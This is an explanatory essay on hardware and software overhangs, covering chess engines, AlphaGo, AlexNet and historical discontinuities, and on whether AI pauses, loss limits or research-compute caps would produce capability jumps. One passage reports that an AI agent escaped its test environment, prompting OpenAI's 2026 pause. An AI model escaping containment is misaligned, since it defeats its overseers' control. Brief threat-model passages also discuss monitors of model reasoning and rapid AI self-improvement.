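Chess programmers usually quote a gain of 70 points per doubling, but only the third row here matches that figure. In a similar test of another program, Houdini 3, the gain per doubling also fell, from 280 points at low speeds to 79 at high speeds. Draws may explain part of the decline, because they become more common as both sides approach perfect play and so hide differences in strength.

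Computer chess provides one case in which hardware improved suddenly while most of the software stayed the same. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play each other on standard computers. In 2008 it moved some of them from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one with four processor cores. The average program gained 120 rating points, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. The best programs on the list had been gaining about 50 points a year, so the gain equalled more than two years of normal progress.

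That rise is large and fast enough to count as a capability jump. It came from a small hardware overhang, because shops had sold better computers for years before the association adopted them. The top rating rose even more, by about four years' progress beyond the trend, because Rybka 3, a strong new program, joined the list at the same time.

### How long chess hardware waited for software

*Measuring hardware overhang*, an earlier post from 2020 by the same experimenter, estimated when home computers first became fast enough to play at Kasparov's level with modern software. The experimenter ran 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slowed-down versions of it and a series of older programs, then used old benchmarks to match each playing speed to the processors of a particular year. The first processor fast enough was a 100 MHz model sold in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory.

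The 2021 post repeated the calculation with Stockfish speeds measured on old processors and moved the date to 1997. Real chess programs on home computers reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so the hardware had been good enough for roughly ten years before the software was.

The correct date may be earlier than the one in either post. The 1997 date seems to be based on about one second per move, but championship games allow around three minutes. A 386 processor from 1989, which the 2021 post lists at 1,000 positions a second, could examine 180,000 positions in three minutes. The table above gives a rating of about 3,000 for that many positions, though the small memory of a 1989 computer would have lowered the rating.

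Chess therefore had a hardware overhang that lasted at least a decade, but no program suddenly leapt ahead when the software caught up. The software improved through many small changes, each of which used the existing hardware a little better. Shulman and Sandberg argue that late software leads to an abrupt transition because one missing idea arrives all at once, but no single idea accounted for most of the improvement in chess.

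The reverse test runs old software on new hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the new one, but good home processors had become only about eight times as fast. That eightfold increase was worth 189 rating points, or 63 per doubling. The full gap between the versions was 379 points on one rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, so hardware explains 30–50% of the progress. The experiment used only very fast games, in which extra speed may improve play more than in long ones.

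The gap is far wider for older programs. Rebel 6, from one of the strongest series of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish 14 when both ran on a modern computer. Better software has also mattered in SAT solving, the search for values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, which has more practical uses than chess. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, compared 20-year-old programs on new computers with new programs on 20-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

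### AlphaGo on one machine and on many

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, could run on one computer or on many at once. It searched through possible continuations, using one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. DeepMind published ratings for both versions at two seconds per move. The last column shows the average rise in rating per doubling of the GPU count since the row above.

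| GPUs | Ordinary processors | Rating | Points per doubling of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 | |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 | 16 |
| 112 | 764 | 3079 | 176 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 | 94 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 | 42 |

Adding a second GPU helped a lot, presumably because a single one could not keep up with the search. The later figures are erratic, partly because DeepMind also changed the number of parallel searches. From eight GPUs to 280, each doubling added an average of 54 points.

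The main distributed version of AlphaGo used 176 GPUs, 22 times as many as the single-machine version, and won 77% of the games between them. Its rating was 250 points higher, a gap of about one amateur rank. The best Go programs had been gaining roughly one rank a year, so DeepMind could get about a year of progress just by switching to the larger system, which it already had.

The neural networks made a much larger difference. Without them, AlphaGo had a rating of 1457 on the single machine, compared with 2890 for the full program. This gain depended partly on hardware, because the networks ran on the eight GPUs, which the version without networks did not use. GPUs had been available before, but Go programmers had little use for them until they had networks to run.

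Doubling the search can add more playing strength than doubling the number of GPUs. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open copy of DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, found that doubling the search per move still added about 200 rating points to the finished program. Some of the difference probably comes from communication between GPUs, because twice as many GPUs don't complete twice as much useful search. Matches between two versions of the same program also tend to exaggerate the gap in strength, as the Stockfish ratings show.

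In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself without studying human games. *Truth from Zero* (2017) gives its rating as 5185, over 1,500 points above the best human players. The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had a rating of 3739 and played on 48 of Google's TPUs, whereas AlphaGo Zero used four. However, AlphaGo Zero's training used much more compute, so hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

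Games probably overstate how much extra hardware can improve general AI systems when the software stays the same. A chess or Go program can always spend more time looking further ahead, and the rules determine who has won. A language model can make similar use of extra attempts only if something can check its answers. The game experiments also measure the compute used to run a finished program, so they are evidence about an inference overhang and do not show how much stronger the program would have become with more training.

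### AlexNet and gaming chips

A better example of hardware helping with training is AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012. In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate as 28.2% in 2010 and 15.3% for AlexNet. Without additional training images, AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%. The best rival in 2012 had an error rate of about 26%.

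AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's improvement was equal to three to six years of progress at the previous rate, depending on whether one measures progress by the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. The contest had existed for only two years, so the previous rate is very uncertain. Even the lowest estimate is well above the one year needed to count as a capability jump.

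The jump depended on three things that are hard to separate:

- **Chips.** The researchers trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming GPUs, which cost about $500 each. An ordinary processor would have taken months.
- **Data.** ImageNet supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs. A network with 60 million connections would largely have memorised a much smaller collection instead of learning general patterns.
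- **Method.** Networks of this general type date from the 1980s. The abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)* credits a simpler artificial neuron that trains faster, an efficient GPU program and a new way to prevent memorisation.

The researchers measured the effect of the second GPU by training a network about half as wide on one GPU. Its error rate was 1.2 percentage points higher, a small difference compared with the ten-point lead over the best rival. Every other team had the same photographs and could have bought the same GPUs, so the chips alone cannot explain the lead. But without GPUs, each experiment would have taken months, making the method too slow to develop. Removing any one factor would have removed most of the gain, so it makes little sense to give each a percentage.

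AlexNet drew on a hardware overhang. In 2007, Nvidia had made its gaming GPUs easy to program for other purposes, and AlexNet was trained on two of the tens of millions of such chips that manufacturers were selling each year. Other researchers had already won smaller image contests with GPU-trained networks in 2011, so the change was less sudden than it appears from the ImageNet results alone.

Developers then took years to use up this overhang. OpenAI later calculated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold in the roughly five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Compute could grow this much because AI had started with a tiny share of the world's chips. By the end of 2026, a leading developer could increase its compute only about six- to eightfold by taking over every AI chip already running.

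### Sudden progress in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden progress in 38 trends, including ship size, explosive power and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers extended each trend and calculated how many years early a new result had arrived. For example, if a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it is 95 years ahead of its trend.

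AI Impacts judged that ten events had clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. About a third of the trends had at least one such event. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so a typical technology probably has fewer. On average, these large jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

Grace (2020), who summarised the study, found that some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 an aeroplane made the crossing nonstop, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A steadily improving AI system might likewise become useful for a job all at once when it reaches the reliability the job requires, even without a sudden increase in hardware.

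The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, is a parallel to an unusually large training run. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a ship that size was a good idea. It never filled its cargo holds, lost money for years, and remained the largest ship by many measures for about four decades. An owner with enough money can sometimes build something far larger than anything before it, but the result may not be useful enough for anyone to repeat.

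AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in chess or image recognition. Ten years is a very high threshold for a field that changes so quickly, which weakens this as evidence against sudden progress in AI. AlexNet and the 2008 chess result both fell below the threshold, although each was equal to several years of progress. The study also found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. A sudden gain may therefore signal that faster progress will follow.

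### The search for other overhangs

In a separate survey, AI Impacts looked for technologies where something outside the field had stopped progress while an important input kept improving. If overhangs are common, such a technology should catch up quickly once work resumes. AI Impacts checked the 21 case studies from the earlier project and a database of 135 technologies, several hundred graphs in all, and found no clear example.

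The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record then rose very quickly for two years. It did not quite return to the earlier trend, and another pause followed. The delay may have been so long partly because few people were willing to spend much money on record-breaking cars.

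Progress in optical cables also paused and then caught up rapidly, but the cause was the technology itself, because engineers had to make three changes at once for the next generation of cables to work. Readers suggested American aircraft carriers as another case, since treaties limited them between the world wars and the United States then built them in large numbers. The survey found the data on navy sizes too unreliable to use, and the war explains the building programme at least as well as an overhang does.

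A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that AI may differ from most of these technologies. In many fields, progress depends mainly on research into the technology itself, so little potential for a later jump builds up when that research stops. AI progress may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

The cases above partly support the objection. The clearest overhangs, in jet engines and gaming GPUs, formed when another industry paid to improve the input. Hardware also accounted for a substantial share of recent progress in chess, though perhaps less than half. But AI companies now fund most AI chip development themselves, so compute might not keep getting cheaper as quickly if they stopped buying chips.

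## Whether a pause or a limit on training stores up an overhang

Opponents of pausing AI often argue that a pause would store up an overhang. If developers are barred from training bigger models while chipmakers keep selling chips, AI could leap ahead when the pause ends. The chips accumulated over a two-year pause would add about eight months of ordinary progress, too little for a capability jump. Software improvements left unused for the same two years could add more than a year of progress, so the risk of a jump depends heavily on whether a limit allows software research to continue.

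### The argument and its advocates

The argument has four steps:

1. A rule stops developers from training models above a certain size.
2. Chipmakers keep improving their chips and selling more of them.
3. The rule ends, and developers may use all the new chips at once.
4. The next models are far more capable than the last, and nobody has had time to learn from anything in between.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related argument in 2023 for building powerful AI soon. He wrote that the transition would probably be slower if powerful AI arrived early, because there would be less of a compute overhang. On this view, the first very capable systems should need so much of the world's hardware that nobody can run thousands of them.

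In the same year, Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, applied the argument to a pause. Belrose expected safety research to stall during a pause, because researchers would have no stronger models to test their ideas on, and expected capability to jump when the pause ended. Belrose argued that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, safety research had produced mostly theory, much of it misleading. If that is right, a pause uses up time without preparing anyone for the jump that follows, which is a much stronger case against pausing than hardware overhang alone. Belrose still ranked a sudden jump below the danger that a global authority strong enough to enforce a pause might become a tyranny.

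Some supporters of a moratorium conceded that pausing and then removing every limit would make a fast transition more likely. They said nobody was proposing this, since they wanted a pause that would lead to lasting international rules. Belrose doubted that those rules would ever come, which would leave only the temporary pause.

### Catching up or resuming

Stein-Perlman describes two simplified models of what happens after a limit ends. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as they are allowed to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves AI two years behind where it would have been. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but does not know where.

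OpenAI's recent history offers a little evidence for each. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company says it did so "at a real competitive cost". A company that could catch up completely would have lost little, so this favours the second model, although the pause was short and OpenAI has an interest in saying the pause hurt it. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 looks more like catching up, though OpenAI seems to have needed better software first. In other technologies, AI Impacts found no clear case of an overhang that built up during a pause.

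A leap would happen only if the limit ended suddenly or developers evaded it. Stein-Perlman suggests that the rule might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival country's success. A limit that rises gradually avoids the problem. If the permitted size of a training run doubled every three months, developers would need more than nine months to use a ninefold increase in compute.

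Developers would also have to train much larger models without practice at the sizes in between. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the developer did one of 10^27 a year earlier. But the practice could take less than a year. A developer with nine times its old number of chips could do a run three times the old size in 30 days, then one nine times the old size in 90 days. The two runs would take four months even if both worked the first time, and reinforcement learning would add to that.

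Other inputs would grow more slowly during a pause, because better AI normally speeds up research, brings in revenue, attracts investors and researchers, and generates useful data. Stein-Perlman therefore considers a full catch-up less realistic than the simple model implies.

### What two years of stored chips are worth

Suppose a rule freezes the largest training run for two years while the world's stock of AI computing power triples each year. A developer whose fleet grows at the same rate, and which gives the same share of it to its largest run as before, can then train with nine times the compute. At the earlier central estimate of 24-fold annual growth in effective compute, the gain is

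12 × ln(9) / ln(24) ≈ 8 months

The developer regains eight of the 24 months it lost. The stock of chips would have to keep tripling for almost three years to provide a year's progress on its own.

The supply of computing power might not keep growing as fast during a pause, because investors might put less money into chip design, factories and data centres. Defenders of the overhang argument reply that chipmakers have other customers and that demand for running existing models would keep rising.

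In 2026, those who argue that a pause or limit on training would store up an overhang have the better case for its first year or two. Developers already use much of their compute to serve customers, and if investors were right about the size of TSMC's wafer shortage, demand for wafers could fall by about a quarter without reducing output. A longer limit would probably hurt investment more, since much of the industry's growth depends on selling better models.

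The table shows the effect of slower investment. It assumes that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, and that software efficiency would normally grow sixfold a year. The last column adds two years of software gains that developers have found but not used.

| During the two years | Increase in compute when the limit ends | Progress from chips alone | Progress from chips and stored software |
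|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of computing power triples each year | 9-fold | 8 months | 22 months |
| Spending on chips stays flat | 3-fold | 4 months | 18 months |
| Spending on chips halves | 2-fold | 3 months | 16 months |

Software accounts for most of the possible leap. Even with no new chips, a 36-fold gain in efficiency would equal about 14 months. The last column is close to a worst case, because researchers cannot find out which methods work at large scale without doing large training runs. If software efficiency grew only sixfold over the whole two years, the first row would be 15 months.

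Some advocates give far larger numbers. One calculation for a three-year pause multiplies a 64-fold gain in compute per dollar, a 64-fold gain from algorithms and an eightfold rise in budgets to get about 32,000. The first factor assumes three chip generations, each four times as good as the last. At the recent growth rate of 30% a year, compute per dollar would rise only 2.2-fold in three years. The total would then be about 1,100, or roughly 26 months of progress after a 36-month pause.

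A limit on research can also leave every chip in use. Suppose developers normally use 64% of their compute for research that makes models more capable, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, and a rule allows only 15%. The other chips serve customers or do safety research. When the rule ends, research compute can rise by a factor of 64/15, or about 4.3. Used for a larger training run, that increase is worth about five months. The factor is the same whether the rule lasts six months or five years, because the permitted research compute grows with the fleet. If the rule instead fixed research compute at its starting amount, two years of annual tripling would again allow a ninefold increase.

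### Time gained and time lost

A large leap after a pause does not by itself make the pause harmful, because the pause has already delayed progress. Suppose AI would normally take 24 months to go from today's level to a dangerous one. If a limit holds it at today's level for two years and it then catches up in six months, it reaches the dangerous level after 30 months. The world gains six months overall, but it has the intermediate models for only six months instead of 24.

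Whether this is a bad trade depends on how much safety researchers need those models. Stein-Perlman thinks time is worth more near the end, when researchers have stronger systems to study and governments better understand what they face. But many people who hold this view expect the last stage to take only a year or two even without a pause. If they are right, an overhang shortens that stage by much only if developers can use it up within months. Chips alone are unlikely to make that possible, but chips and stored software together might.

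Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument for other reasons in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect intelligence to have thresholds. An AI that takes up much of the world's hardware might be smart enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and soon afterwards there could be a thousand AIs that think far faster than people. This is a good objection to Altman's hope for a gradual transition, but the leap comes largely from software. A defender of the overhang argument could add that fewer chips would at least mean fewer copies on the first day.

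They also point to the inference overhang. Racing ahead can't prevent that, though it might keep it smaller in absolute terms.

Yudkowsky and Soares's deeper objection is that nobody knows how to make AIs care about what their designers want, and that building stronger ones sooner won't solve this. Belrose disagrees and regards experiments on capable models as the main source of progress in safety. Yudkowsky and Soares also call Altman's argument an excuse, since he went on to build far more computing hardware. That is a fair criticism of Altman, but it doesn't show that his argument is wrong.

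### Limits based on loss

By late 2026 the debate had moved from pausing AI to "pacing" it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes it from halting progress and resuming later, because pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it. Pacing can still store up some kind of overhang.

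In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based mainly on pretraining loss. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that loss, or the equivalent measure perplexity, is a good common yardstick for AI companies. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

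Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be, but expects major new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's newest models have a loss just under 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Loss would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 in about eight months at the rate that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, or in four and a half years at the 2022 to 2025 rate.

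Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea a week later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. As Constantin reports, they would allow looser limits as safety methods improve, but they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A limit on loss lets both chips and pretraining methods accumulate. Researchers can keep finding better methods and use them to reach the permitted loss with less computing power, but not to go below it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that a company that broke the limit could quickly return to roughly the old trend. Someone could also leak or steal the accumulated methods. They suggest limiting research on pretraining algorithms as well.

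In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) describes Kaplan's objection that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and would give them time to look for better training methods. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit at GPT-4's loss would therefore have held back little of OpenAI's progress over that time.

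Reinforcement learning also shrinks the overhang, because developers use some of their chips and discoveries as they go. But it makes the limit less effective. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, the limit might not prevent an acceleration even if everyone obeyed it.

Companies could also evade the limit. Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives some correct tokens zero probability. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still favour adopting the limit, because the benefit of even a temporary delay may outweigh the harm from the overhang, and the limit might last or rise only gradually.

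### A cap on research compute

The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, prefers to limit how much compute companies use for research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year is probably too little, so they say governments should use the time to set up something more durable.

The cap covers experiments, training, data preparation and the AI agents that do this work. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% would slow software progress to about half its normal speed if the supply of labour stayed the same. If AI agents did most of the work, the cap would reduce the supply of labour too, and progress might slow to a quarter of its normal speed. Developers would lose a year of software progress every two years at half speed, or every 16 months at a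 quarter, so a one-year delay is plausible if the cap lasts that long.

The chips freed by a cap would mostly go to serving customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, which leaves 19% of compute for capability research, the customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, while safety and other research rises from 4% to 11%. Chips accumulate, but developers use new algorithms as they find them. Lifting the cap would not by itself give developers the discoveries they would have made with more compute.

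A company could easily reverse the cap by moving chips from customers back to research within days, and Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that capability would then advance in a spike. By the earlier calculation, the direct gain from a larger training run would be about five months. The company would also lose many of its customers, which may discourage it from reversing the cap unless a rival provokes it. If companies published audited figures for their compute use, perhaps every two weeks, as Larsen and Dean want, others would probably notice a reversal.

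A developer could give safety research compute that would otherwise serve customers, rather than take it from capability research. The economist Li Gan (2026) models this policy in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The dates of new capabilities stay the same in the model, so such a policy would create no overhang in capability research. In one version, it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. But this reduction depends heavily on the assumption about how much extra compute improves safety.

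Another proposal, a deployment lag, would require developers to do their research with models that are months old. This stores up finished models, which a company could start using within hours. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, and says the two would ideally be combined.

| Limit | What can accumulate | How quickly a developer could use it |
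|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the size of training runs | chips and software | months, probably in several steps |
| Limit on pretraining loss | chips and pretraining methods | months, for pretraining and reinforcement learning |
| 15% cap on research compute | chips serving customers | days to move the chips, months to train a model |
| Deployment lag | finished models | hours |

### Rivals and hidden chips

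Any of these limits may fail because someone outside it keeps going. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than compute. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape a limit can do more. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,000 H100s today, but after two years of sixfold annual gains in software, about 900 could do the same work. Inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters, and a government that knew this might abandon the agreement before anyone broke it. Carlsmith still favours trying hard to build the ability to slow AI, and counts overhangs as one of several possible drawbacks.

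Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), expects that China might steal the accumulated algorithms and that the limit would then suddenly end. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on research compute, partly because they leave less to steal.

Parrack's analysis for Forethought, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), treats chips held back from research as an advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack argues that the United States could slow its research, keep running AI for the economy and the military, and still match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips. If China began to pull ahead, American companies could move chips back into research. This reserve makes it safer for a country to slow down, but only if the country can lift the limit quickly, and a sudden jump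 in capability would also require lifting it quickly.
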